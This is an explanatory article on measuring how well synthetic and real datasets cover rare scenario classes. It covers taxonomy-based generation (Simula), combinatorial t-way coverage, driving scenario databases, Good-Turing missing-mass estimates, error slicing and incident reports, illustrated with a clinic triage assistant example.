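To generate data, the model first writes sampling strategies, which specify which trees to combine and how to weight each combination. A strategy for children's stories might leave out horror. The system then draws a node from each tree, such as house cat, poem and travel enthusiast, and the model turns these into a fuller prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a house cat's adventure. The model makes a chosen fraction of the prompts harder and then writes the items. Finally, it checks each item against its requirements, and the system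 revises or discards any that fail. For questions with a right answer, the model considers separately whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a prompt suggests.

This procedure removes one cause of missing classes. An ordinary generator produces a rare class only as often as its probabilities allow, whereas Simula can draw a rare leaf as often as a common one. The number of items still limits coverage. If the trees allow 200 combinations and the dataset has 100 items, it can cover at most half of the combinations.

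Davidson and colleagues measure coverage by giving a model the whole tree and having it assign each item to the most relevant node. (The model can assign items wrongly, which is a separate problem.) They then calculate coverage at each level:

coverage at level d = nodes at level d with at least one item / all nodes at level d

The coverage of the clinic's synthetic test set depends on which level of the tree you measure. If the tree has two top headings, emergency and routine, the set covers 100% of the top level. But it covers only 18 of the 20 leaves, or 90%, because overdose and sepsis are missing.

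### How much of an expert's tree a model finds

Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six written by experts. They used another model call to judge which expert nodes had an equivalent in Simula's tree, and which of Simula's nodes were relevant, well placed and not duplicates.

| Expert taxonomy | Expert nodes that Simula found | Simula nodes judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 99.3% | 98.7% |
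| Risks of language models | 86.7% | 100% |
| Minerals | 76.2% | 34.0% |
| Harmful online content | 74.9% | 98.0% |
| Logical fallacies | 72.6% | 91.9% |
| Classes of animals | 45.8% | 92.6% |

On average, Simula found about three quarters of the expert nodes, compared with about half when the model expanded the tree without the repeated proposals and criticism. This average hides large differences between subjects. Simula recovered almost every chemical element, which any chemistry textbook lists, but fewer than half of the classes of animals. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether results for a new subject will be closer to those for elements or animals.

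The experts' trees also had gaps. For logical fallacies, Simula added 1.7 valid new nodes for every node in the expert's tree. But the judge came from the same model family as the generator, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that models may prefer text written by models. They suggest repeating the comparison with separate models.

### Can a taxonomy grade the data it helped to produce?

Davidson and colleagues drew 1,000 items from each synthetic dataset and each matching real one, and assigned them to Simula's trees. The real datasets almost always covered less of them than the full system's output did, and the full system's advantage showed at the deeper levels. The equal sample sizes make this comparison fairer than many, but it still favored the synthetic data, because Simula had generated that data from the same trees.

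Suppose a subject has 120 scenario classes and a model's taxonomy lists 90 of them. A synthetic dataset generated from the taxonomy covers 85 of the 90 and none of the other 30. A real dataset covers 60 of the 90 and 25 of the other 30. Each dataset covers 85 of the 120 classes, or 71%, but measured against the taxonomy, the synthetic dataset scores 94% and the real one 67%. Davidson and colleagues conclude that real data miss large parts of their subjects, which assumes that the taxonomies are comprehensive. Their own comparison with experts gives reason to doubt that assumption.

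The same bias makes a low score believable. If a generator fails to fill a leaf in its own taxonomy after being instructed to, something has gone wrong, and the developers know where to look. A high score mainly shows that the generator followed its instructions. To test whether the dataset covers the subject, someone else should write a second taxonomy from incident reports or professional rules, preferably before seeing the data, and a different model should assign the items. Even comparisons between versions of Simula need some care, because the simplest versions drew only from the top level of each tree and so had little chance of covering the deeper levels.

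Training results are less circular because the trained model is scored on real benchmark questions. Davidson and colleagues generated 512,000 items for each of five benchmarks in cybersecurity, law, school mathematics and other academic subjects, and used them to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Among the versions of Simula, the full system almost always gave the best results. On the task of naming the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, the small model's accuracy rose from 40% to about 65%, close to the 70% of the larger model that wrote the training data.

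Drawing from the full depth of the trees didn't always help by itself. It did no better than the simplest version on the law questions, and on school mathematics, accuracy improved slightly more slowly as the dataset grew. Adding more varied and difficult prompts for each combination fixed this, but the difficult items helped only when the larger model could answer them. On law, the larger model got 57% of the questions right, its own check rejected 61% of the items, and the small model improved only when more of the easier items were added.

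All these scores are averages over real test questions, so they can't show whether the small model improved on rare classes. If the real benchmarks lack some classes in Simula's trees, the scores would not reflect any improvement on those classes.

### Trees that repeat themselves

*From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (Chellingi, G and Bagal, October 2026) showed how easily a machine-made taxonomy can pass the usual checks. The researchers, from the customer feedback analysis company Enterpret, had a coding agent running GPT-5.6-Sol build four taxonomies from feedback on two commercial products. They then compared these with the taxonomies already in use for the products.

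A judge model checked whether each name matched its description, whether each node belonged under its parent, and whether siblings were distinct. The agent's trees did well, with 97% to 100% of names matching their descriptions. They also covered more of the terms in the products' documentation than the existing taxonomies did. For one product, the agent's two trees covered 74% and 86% of the terms, compared with 72% for the existing taxonomy. For the other, they covered 90% and 91%, compared with 80%.

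But between 97.7% and 100% of the leaves in the agent's trees repeated the full name of a broader category above them, compared with 13.9% and 2.9% in the existing taxonomies. In one of the agent's trees, all 158 nodes at the second level had exactly one child. If every item is assigned to a leaf, coverage at the third level of such a tree always equals coverage at the second, so the extra level only appears to add detail.

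Chellingi and colleagues argue that coverage checks encourage people to create a node for each term, because that is the easiest way to cover a list of terms. For the first product, the tree with the best term coverage also divided the feedback worst, placing 76.4% of records under more than one top-level heading, compared with 19.8% in the existing taxonomy. If one record can count towards several classes, a small dataset can appear to cover many of them.

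A leaf that repeats a broader category's name can still be useful. "Stroke in pregnancy" repeats "stroke" but may deserve its own leaf. In one of the agent's trees for the second product, 97.7% of leaves repeated a broader category's name, yet on average 74% of the main words in a leaf's name were new, compared with 81% in the existing taxonomy. The gap was much larger for the first product, with 33% and 34% in the agent's trees and 76% in the existing taxonomy. The study used only one agent, and the existing taxonomies were likely to do well because the process that produced them was designed around similar checks. Developers can test their own trees more directly by asking an expert whether two neighbouring leaves differ in the correct response or in how serious an error would be, and merging them if they differ in neither.

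Machine-made trees can also be too shallow, which matters for rare cases because the most specific classes sit at the bottom. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the papers cited in 72 surveys of AI research and had them organise the papers into trees. The experts' trees averaged 4.86 levels, and none of the models' 70 standard runs reached that depth. In a separate test, the models that did reach it split the subject into fragments.

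The same experiment suggests that one expert's tree should not be treated as the truth. When two people independently grouped the same papers, their agreement score was 23%, where 0 is chance and 100% is identical. The models' groupings scored higher, at 36%, when compared with the published surveys. People did much better than models on a measure that also includes the categories above each paper. Simula's figure of three quarters might therefore have been quite different with other experts.

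### Counting combinations

A tree can list every relevant condition and still miss a dangerous combination. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driving system whose camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A dataset could contain plenty of white trucks and bright skies without showing them together.

Suppose the clinic's developers choose four factors for their test messages:

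| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | under three months; three months to 64 years; 65 or over | 3 |
| Time since it began | minutes; hours; days; weeks | 4 |
| Main symptom | fever; rash; vomiting; breathlessness; slurred speech | 5 |
| Recent head injury | no; yes | 2 |

There are 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 full combinations. Each added factor multiplies the number, so covering every full combination soon becomes impossible. Software testers therefore often cover every combination of just a few factors at a time. A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors and ignores the others, so "vomiting with a recent head injury" is a 2-way combination, or pair.

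t-way coverage = different valid t-way combinations in the dataset / all valid t-way combinations

There are 3×4 + 3×5 + 3×2 + 4×5 + 4×2 + 5×2 = 71 pairs here, including one impossible pair, a baby with slurred speech. Each message covers six pairs, one for each combination of two factors. Covering all 71 still takes at least 20 messages, because there are 20 pairs of time and symptom and each message can contain only one of them.

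Twenty messages are also enough. The developers number each factor's values from 0 and write one message for each pair of time and symptom. They add the pair's two numbers, then use the remainder after dividing by 3 to choose the patient and the remainder after dividing by 2 to choose whether there was a head injury. For example, vomiting (2) that began hours ago (1) gives a sum of 3, with remainders of 0 and 1, so the message is about a baby with a recent head injury.

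The 20 messages cover all the pairs but only 80 of the 154 three-way combinations (52%) and 20 of the 120 full combinations (17%). Only one message is about vomiting that began hours ago, and it mentions a head injury, so the set doesn't test whether the assistant would also handle the far more common case of a stomach bug correctly. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 60 messages. A coverage figure for combinations should therefore state t.

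With more factors, there are far fewer pairs to cover than full combinations. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) considers traffic scenes with 20 conditions that each have three values. These give about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 three-way combinations (the paper gives 10,260, a third of the correct number). The paper's term for measuring coverage over a few conditions at a time is projection coverage.

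### Why pairs might be enough, and when they aren't

The case for testing small combinations of factors comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite a series of studies which found that one or two factors cause most software failures and larger numbers of factors cause progressively fewer. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) states that testing two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90% of failures, but notes that a fault involving more factors can escape.

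This is less clearly true of learned systems. A conventional program often fails because one condition in its code is wrong, and any input that meets the condition will reveal the fault. A neural network can respond to small differences that no factor describes. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* describes an object detector whose output varied with the type and colour of a vehicle and with the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, which few people would have thought to list as a factor.

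Kuhn and colleagues also show that total coverage can hide a poorly covered pair of factors. In their example, four on/off factors have 24 possible pairs of values, and the tests cover 19 of them, or 79%. But for two of the factors, the tests cover only two of the four possible combinations. The researchers therefore also report the lowest coverage for any pair of factors, which is 50% here.

NIST and Virginia Tech have since adapted these methods to machine-learning data. Their joint project, NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, includes teaching material and a tool for exploring a dataset's coverage. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets by the combinations they contain. If T is the set of combinations in one dataset and S is the set in the other:

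set difference coverage = combinations in T that are missing from S / all combinations in T

If T comes from real messages and S from synthetic ones, the result is the share of real combinations that the synthetic dataset lacks, so zero is the best score despite the name.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the measure on images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map that places similar images together. They counted an image as uncovered if any two of its values never appeared together in an upright image.

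| Rotation | Uncovered images, out of about 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

The classifier did worse on uncovered images at every angle, and Cody and colleagues take this as evidence against an earlier claim that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. Part of the reason may be that the uncovered images look less like the training data, since rotation moves some images to parts of the map that the upright version of the digit rarely reaches. But the exact pair of values carried some information that the region alone didn't. When the researchers counted every image in an affected region as uncovered, the gap shrank to four points at 15° and reversed at 90°.

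Without the map region, coverage had no relationship with accuracy, because the loop and the darkness hardly change when an image rotates. The usefulness of a combination count depends on which factors are chosen. A team that chose only the loop and the darkness could have reported excellent coverage of rotated digits and learned nothing about why the classifier failed on them.

### Combinations that can't occur

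One of the 20 messages in the recipe above describes a baby under three months whose speech has been slurred for days. Babies that young don't speak, so the message makes no sense. Making the patient older fixes it and leaves every other pair covered. Excluding the impossible pair leaves 70 valid pairs, all of which the dataset covers. If the impossible pair were counted, the highest possible score would be 70 out of 71, or 98.6%.

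One impossible pair makes little difference, but many would make the score misleading. Suppose 30 of 100 cells can't occur. A dataset that covers every possible cell would score only 70%, and one that misses 21 possible cells would get the same score if it had invalid data in 21 impossible ones. Cheng and colleagues let experts write rules that exclude impossible cells. In their example, one rule cuts the number of cells from 27 to 21 and raises the measured coverage of the same six data points from 11% to 14%.

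The opposite mistake, removing a combination that is only rare, is more dangerous because it both deletes part of the tail and raises the score. When most combinations are valid, Husain and Shankar recommend generating all of them and having a language model filter out the invalid ones. When many are invalid, they suggest having the model propose combinations directly, although they warn that this misses rare scenarios. A model that filters combinations could also miss rare scenarios by rejecting unusual combinations as implausible. Developers should therefore keep the rejected combinations and have an expert read them. Explicit rules make this easier because an expert can judge a rule such as "a baby can't have slurred speech" once instead of checking every message it affects.

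Set difference coverage avoids the problem because its denominator contains only combinations that appear in the real data. It therefore leaves out possible combinations that the real data lack.

### Why equal counting ignores severity

In the clinic example, a dataset that lacks only "fever in a baby under three months" covers 69 of the 70 valid pairs, or 98.6%. A dataset that lacks only "rash that began weeks ago" gets the same score, even though the first gap could hide a fatal error and the second probably hides a delayed appointment.

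The developers can weight each pair by the severity of an error in it, then divide the weight of the covered pairs by the total weight. If the fever pair has a weight of 100 and the other 69 pairs have a weight of 1 each, the first dataset scores 69/169, or 41%, and the second scores 168/169, or 99%. These weights are as debatable as the ones for error rates, and developers can likewise vary them to see whether the conclusion changes. They can also publish the list of uncovered pairs, which requires no weights and is more useful for filling the gaps.

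Cheng and colleagues use weights differently: to set how many items each cell needs. In one example, two values each have a weight of 3, so a cell that contains both needs 3 × 3 = 9 items. This is a sensible way to require more evidence where errors are more serious. But their total counts required items, so many cells with small requirements can still outweigh one important cell.

Some published scores give equal weight to very broad dimensions. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods for generating driving scenarios on six dimensions, including road types, complexity and the presence of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. It scores each dimension from 0.1 to 1 and multiplies the average by 100. A method with the minimum score for vulnerable road users and full marks on everything else would still get 85 out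 of 100, so the score alone is a poor basis for choosing a method to test a car for city streets.

### Scenario databases for automated driving

Automated driving has gone further than most fields in making such lists a formal part of safety assessment. A manufacturer first defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which it designed the system to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. An assessment framework proposed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe requires the test scenarios to cover this domain adequately. The international standard ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing the operational design domain, and ISO 34504 provides tags for categorising scenarios.

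*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) applies the idea to datasets for training cars to perceive city streets. The researchers start with typical uses of the vehicle, derive scenarios from them, and break each scenario into elements using a six-layer model that runs from the road itself to moving objects, weather and digital information. After writing these requirements, they check which elements existing datasets lack, choose places and conditions for new recordings to fill the gaps, and repeat the process until coverage is adequate.

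De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, show how much the result depends on the way the categories and thresholds are set. They combine scenario categories, such as a car cutting in, with tags, such as the presence of a truck. N is the number of recorded scenarios with a given category and tag, and n is the number required:

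tag-based coverage = average over all category–tag cells of min(n, N)/n

The paper's motorway recordings have 10 categories and 18 tags, which makes 180 cells. With n = 10, coverage is 100%. With n = 100, the paper's counts imply coverage of about 96.6%, with nine cells falling short. In eight of the nine, the car at the centre of the scenario is itself changing lanes. The smallest cell has 12 examples.

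De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded driving time falls into at least one category. For the rest of the time, either no nearby vehicle matched any category or there was no other vehicle. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead raises the figure to 100%. They point out that two generic categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also reach 100% but would leave out important details, such as the path of a nearby car.

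More specific categories describe the recordings better, but many of them will contain few examples, which lowers tag-based coverage. A developer's choices can therefore raise one coverage figure while lowering the other. Some combinations of tags are also impossible or unlikely. For example, if the tags include road layouts, a single-lane road will have few or no cut-ins. De Gelder and colleagues accept that 100% coverage may be unnecessary in such cases.

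Simulated driving data can have the gaps that these lists are meant to reveal. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, with real ones from the Argoverse dataset. It describes each scene as a network of road users and counts how often certain patterns occur. One vehicle simply following another appeared in 42.3% of the simulated scenes and 31.8% of the real ones, while several other patterns were missing or under-represented in the simulated data. The paper also compares speeds within each pattern, because the same pattern can take a different form in each dataset.

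De Gelder and colleagues also distinguish the operational design domain from the conditions a vehicle actually meets, and leave it to future research to measure how well the domain covers those conditions. If the domain excludes snow and it snows halfway through a journey, full coverage of the domain provides no evidence about how the car will behave in the snow.

*scenario.center* (2024), which describes a database of real traffic scenarios, states that its developers can argue that the database is complete for one specific use but not for all uses, because different uses need different levels of detail. The same applies to synthetic datasets that people reuse for purposes their makers did not consider. For example, a dataset that covers everything relevant to motorway driving would be incomplete for testing a delivery robot.

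Practitioners have no agreed rule for when to stop adding scenarios. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, engineers described enlarging their collections with road data and generated scenarios, but none reported an established way to tell when coverage was sufficient. One warned that generated critical scenarios can become unrealistic, so a larger collection isn't necessarily better. Adding more tags won't settle the question either, because methods that rely on predefined tags can't detect a scenario that none of the tags describe (*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, 2025).

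## Estimating what no list contains

A scenario taxonomy contains only what its designers thought of. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) object to planning synthetic conversations from hand-written lists of personas or scenarios because this "bounds diversity by the designer's anticipation". They add that a conversation can unfold in too many ways for such lists to cover. Their tutoring data has 24 kinds of move, such as giving a hint or admitting confusion, so there are up to 331,776 possible sequences of just four moves.

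### Planning conversations without a list of scenarios

In their alternative, a small network first plans each conversation as a sequence of moves, and a large language model then writes the words for each move. The planner is a generative flow network, which learns to produce each plan with probability proportional to its score. Suppose three plans score 6, 3 and 1. A planner that learns only to maximise the score will keep producing the first, whereas a generative flow network should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A plan scores well if it resembles real conversations as a whole (in length, for example) and if each move often follows the one before it in real data.

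The table shows coverage measured by integrated β-recall, the score based on the most typical synthetic items. Each comparison used 200 synthetic and 200 real conversations. The last row gives the result for a real sample of the same size.

| Generator | Tutoring, GPT-5.6-Terra | Tutoring, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Emotional support, GPT-5.6-Terra | Emotional support, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
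| Language model alone | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Planner that maximises the score | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Generative flow network | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Real conversations | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The flow network did best in every column but was still far below real data. In emotional support, it did only slightly better than Gemini alone and scored lower on realism (0.52 against 0.78). These scores are also partly based on features of the planned moves, and the paper didn't test whether the finished text followed the plan.

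The comparison also doesn't show that the method beats a good taxonomy. For tutoring, the language model working alone received three example conversations and a short scenario that gave only the outcome and the target length. It might have done much better with a detailed taxonomy like Simula's.

A classifier test gives some idea of what happens to less common cases. Asthana and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic tutoring conversations and tested them on real ones. One task was to recognise whether a conversation had drifted off topic. Always giving the more common answer scored 0.48, which implies it was right about 92% of the time. Classifiers trained on the flow network's conversations scored 0.50 and 0.48, so they had learned almost nothing about drift. A classifier trained on real conversations scored 0.89.

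The method works better for covering many combinations than for covering situations nobody foresaw. People still chose the 24 moves and the 47 features that describe a tutoring conversation. The planner is also designed to match real proportions, so a situation that occurs once in a thousand real conversations should be about as rare in the synthetic ones. Developers can raise the score of a rare pattern, such as prolonged confusion, but only if they think of it.

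### The Good-Turing estimate

It is possible to estimate how often unknown kinds of case occur without knowing what they are. The missing mass is the probability that the next real case belongs to a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of it is:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases in the sample

Alan Turing devised the estimate while working to break the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

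It works because a case that is the only one of its kind in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such cases therefore estimates how often the next case would be of a new kind.

The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, has nearly the same expected value as the missing mass. A kind with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected value of the estimate. These two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite a proof that the estimate's bias is at most 1/n.

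Suppose the clinic collects 10,000 real messages and a nurse sorts them into 50 kinds, of which 12 appear exactly once and 5 exactly twice. The estimated missing mass is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so the clinic should expect about 1,200 of its next million messages to belong to kinds absent from the sample.

### How accurate the estimate is

A general guarantee, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) quote in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is too loose to be useful here. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than:

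1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, this is about 5.1 percentage points, more than 40 times the estimate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million messages.

The bound is so loose partly because it must hold for every possible source. Rajaraman and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the typical error with 10,000 cases is about 0.8 points. Sources close to that worst case have more than 10,000 equally rare kinds, whereas most of a clinic's messages fall into a few common kinds. A narrower range can use the number of kinds in the sample and how many of them appear only once or twice.

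| Method | 95% range for the clinic's missing mass | Type of range |
|---|---|---|
| General guarantee | 0 to 5.2% | Guaranteed for independent draws |
| Favaro and Naulet's bounds (2024) | 0 to 2.8% | Guaranteed for independent draws |
| Chang and colleagues' recommended interval | 0.03% to 0.21% | Approximate |

Chang and colleagues describe the last two methods and compare them on simulated data. The guaranteed ranges contained the true value almost every time but were often too wide to be informative. The approximate interval was much narrower and usually contained the true value about as often as it should. For the clinic, it gives an estimate of 300 to 2,100 messages of unseen kinds per million, which is precise enough to help with planning. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method can reliably estimate the missing mass,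 relative to its size, without some assumptions about the source, so the interval can't be guaranteed for every source.

Tests on real text suggest that the estimate tends to be too low. *Forking* (2026) used it to predict how often a familiar pair of tokens would be followed by a token that had never followed that pair before. The estimates were 87% to 88.5% of the measured rates. For each of two celebrities, Chang and colleagues used a random half of the tweets to predict the number of new words in the other half, and mostly found more than predicted. They suggest this is because topics on social media come and go quickly.

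Good-Turing assumes independent draws, but real messages often arrive in clumps. Suppose each of the 12 patients with a unique problem sends a follow-up message about it. No kind would then appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall to about zero, even though the clinic has learned nothing about other problems. Counting patients instead of messages would fix this. The estimate also assumes a stable source, so messages collected in winter provide little information about heatstroke.

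The estimate also depends on how the nurse sorts the messages. If every message counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%, while using a few broad kinds could bring it to zero. Labelling mistakes can create kinds that don't exist and push the estimate up. For data without clear classes, *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method to distances. The extended method measures the share of items with no other item within a chosen distance, which could be between embeddings.

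### One unseen kind or thousands

The missing mass can be the same whether it consists of many extremely rare kinds or a single, moderately common one, as Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. They instead put an upper limit on the probability of the most common unseen kind.

An argument in one of Kalai and colleagues' proofs gives a simple limit of this sort. At most 1,000 kinds of message can each have a share of 0.1% or more. The chance that 10,000 independent messages miss any given one of these kinds is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. The chance of missing at least one is at most 1,000 times that, or about 4.5%. So the clinic can be 95% confident that it has seen every kind with a share of at least 0.1%, however many kinds exist. The estimated 0.12% of messages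 of unseen kinds is probably spread over several rarer kinds.

Neither figure measures severity. The unseen messages could all be requests for unusual paperwork, or they could all be poisonings. If the assistant got them all wrong, the expected harm per message would rise by about 0.001 for paperwork requests and by 1.2 for poisonings with a severity weight of 1,000. The increase for poisonings is about 40 times the harm from all the assistant's errors on common messages.

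### What the formula measures on synthetic data

Because the draws in a synthetic dataset come from the generator, the formula estimates the chance that the generator's next item will be of a kind it hasn't yet produced. The most serious mistake is to treat that estimate as a fact about the world.

This can be misleading, as the clinic's synthetic test set shows. The set has no messages about overdoses or sepsis but several from every other class. Because no class appears exactly once, the estimated missing mass is zero, yet the two missing emergencies account for 0.2% of patients' messages. Zero may even be correct for the generator, if its sampling settings prevent it from ever describing an overdose.

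A more careful interval doesn't solve the problem. For 10,000 items with no kind appearing exactly once, a version that Chang and colleagues describe allows a missing mass of up to 0.037%. That is well below 0.2% because this interval, too, describes the generator. Generating more messages would narrow the interval, but it would still estimate the wrong quantity.

The formula is useful when the question is about a model itself. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) use it in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* to estimate how many different meanings a language model's answers to a question might have. If n answers contain k meanings, of which f appear only once, the basic estimate is kn/(n − f). For the clinic's test set, this gives 18 classes, the number already present, although the real list has 20. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) similarly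 estimates how much knowledge a model has that hasn't yet appeared in its output. A developer can use such estimates to decide whether generating more data is likely to produce anything new.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) treats the two questions separately. The researchers sample a model's answers to a question and use Good-Turing to estimate the chance that the right answer hasn't appeared yet. Because the model's distribution can differ from the true one, they also calibrate the method on questions with known answers. When the samples may not include the right answer, the method adds an "everything else" option to its list of answers. The guarantee that the list contains the right answer at the chosen rate comes from the calibration on known answers.

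Developers can estimate how much of real use a synthetic dataset lacks by checking it against a fresh random sample of real cases. If 32 of 10,000 fresh messages belong to kinds that the synthetic set lacks, the estimated gap is 0.32%, including kinds that nobody had listed. Good-Turing is most useful when the developers have already used all their real messages to write the list, because checking the list against those same messages would find no gaps.

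### Grouping a system's errors

Developers can learn from an estimate of the missing mass that their list is incomplete, but they still have to find the missing classes. One approach, called slice discovery, is to search for groups of cases on which a system does unusually badly. The clustering that partly separated X-rays with and without chest drains was an early example.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that methods such as GEORGE and Domino can find groups with many errors, but a doctor may not be able to tell what the images in a group have in common. Their method, CAPRA, starts from properties people already understand, such as age, image quality and the part of the body shown. It is meant for hospitals whose images arrive without this information.

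CAPRA first trains models to predict each property from the image. It then uses a small set of images with recorded properties to correct the predicted probabilities, so that they better reflect how often the predictions are right. It compares the diagnostic system's errors across the predicted groups, giving most weight to properties that it can predict reliably and that are linked to large differences in error. Developers can use the results to investigate failures or retrain the system.

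On retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups matched the recorded age groups for 83% of images, compared with 37% for ExMap, which clusters maps of what a model relied on in each image. For body site on skin images, CAPRA matched 82% and ExMap 28%. ExMap did better on beam direction in chest X-rays, with 84% to CAPRA's 71%. Retraining with CAPRA's groups raised accuracy on the worst group in 14 of 15 comparisons and balanced accuracy, which averages over the diagnoses, in 11 of 15.

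In these results, CAPRA does well at finding failures that overall accuracy hides, but it only partly answers the objection about foresight. It can reveal an unsuspected failure on blurred images, but only if somebody included image quality among the properties. It also ignores very small groups, because their error rates are too uncertain. One of the paper's measures requires at least 20 images per group. A dataset would need about 20,000 images to contain, on average, 20 from a class that makes up one image in a thousand.

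Clustering without named properties can find a class that nobody had thought of, but the data must contain examples of it. The clinic's synthetic set has no messages about overdoses, so grouping the errors on it can't reveal a problem with them. The method also depends on the system making errors. If the current assistant handles overdoses well, the class won't stand out, even though the next version might fail on it.

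### Reading incident and near-miss reports

Incident reports are better suited to rare and severe cases because they can cover far more messages than any sample. If a dangerous kind of message occurs once in a million messages, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. Clinics across a country that receive 50 million messages would get about 50 of this kind, and even if staff reported only one in ten, there would probably be about five reports.

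A useful review looks for the conditions behind each incident. If a patient's overdose went unnoticed because a relative wrote the message and described only sleepiness, the developers should check whether their list includes messages written by someone other than the patient. They can then vary the drug, the patient's age and the wording to make a scenario class. Near misses, which aviation has collected for decades, also reveal these conditions and are usually more common than accidents.

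Reports can't show how common a situation is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. People tend to report dramatic harm that they noticed and connected with the system. A message wrongly marked as routine may lead to a death at home that nobody traces back to it. Reports about people or older software may also miss failures specific to a new model.

An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. Colombi and colleagues cite the medical "rule of three", which says that if no events occur in n independent cases, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the clinic handles 10,000 messages without a reported incident, the true rate could still be about 300 per million, even if staff would have noticed every incident.

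### Sampling real use

Reading a random sample of real messages is the most dependable way to find unlisted classes that are only moderately rare. It doesn't require the system to make an error or anyone to report harm. It also shows how common each class is and provides the data for a Good-Turing estimate. It can't reveal the needs of people who don't use the service, such as patients who phone instead because they can't describe their symptoms in writing.

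The number of messages needed rises quickly as the classes become rarer. By the argument above, about 10,000 independent messages are enough for 95% confidence of seeing every class with a share of at least 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% raises the number to about 122,000, and a clinician would have to sort them all.

Developers can find more rare cases per hour by selecting what to read. They might choose messages that are far from every synthetic one, that the assistant was unsure about, or where a nurse overruled it. But such a selection isn't a random sample, so its proportions don't reflect real use and Good-Turing doesn't apply to it directly. It makes sense to keep a smaller random sample for those estimates. That sample can also catch cases where the assistant was confident but wrong and nobody corrected it.

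Colombi and colleagues suggest that developers choose the smallest share that concerns them, then keep sampling until the upper limit on the share of the most common unseen class falls below it. This stopping rule remained reliable in simulations that added many false rare classes, as labelling mistakes would. Rules based on estimated coverage either stopped too early or required much more sampling. The threshold should depend on severity, since a clinic might accept missing a one-in-10,000 request for paperwork but not a one-in-10,000 poisoning. For the poisoning, using incident reports and medical knowledge will usually take less work than sampling another 100,000 messages.

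## Checking that each listed scenario is really present

After developers list the scenario classes, they still have to check that the dataset contains them. Sixty messages may be labelled "overdose" when twenty of them are only questions about where to store tablets. A language model's count of overdose messages may also be a hundred when the dataset has none. Checklist validation is meant to catch both problems. Developers run the same checks on every listed class and record a result for each.

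### Testing one capability at a time

Software engineers have long tested a program's functions one by one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language systems with a method called CheckList. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding an insult to a complaint shouldn't make a system rate it as more positive.

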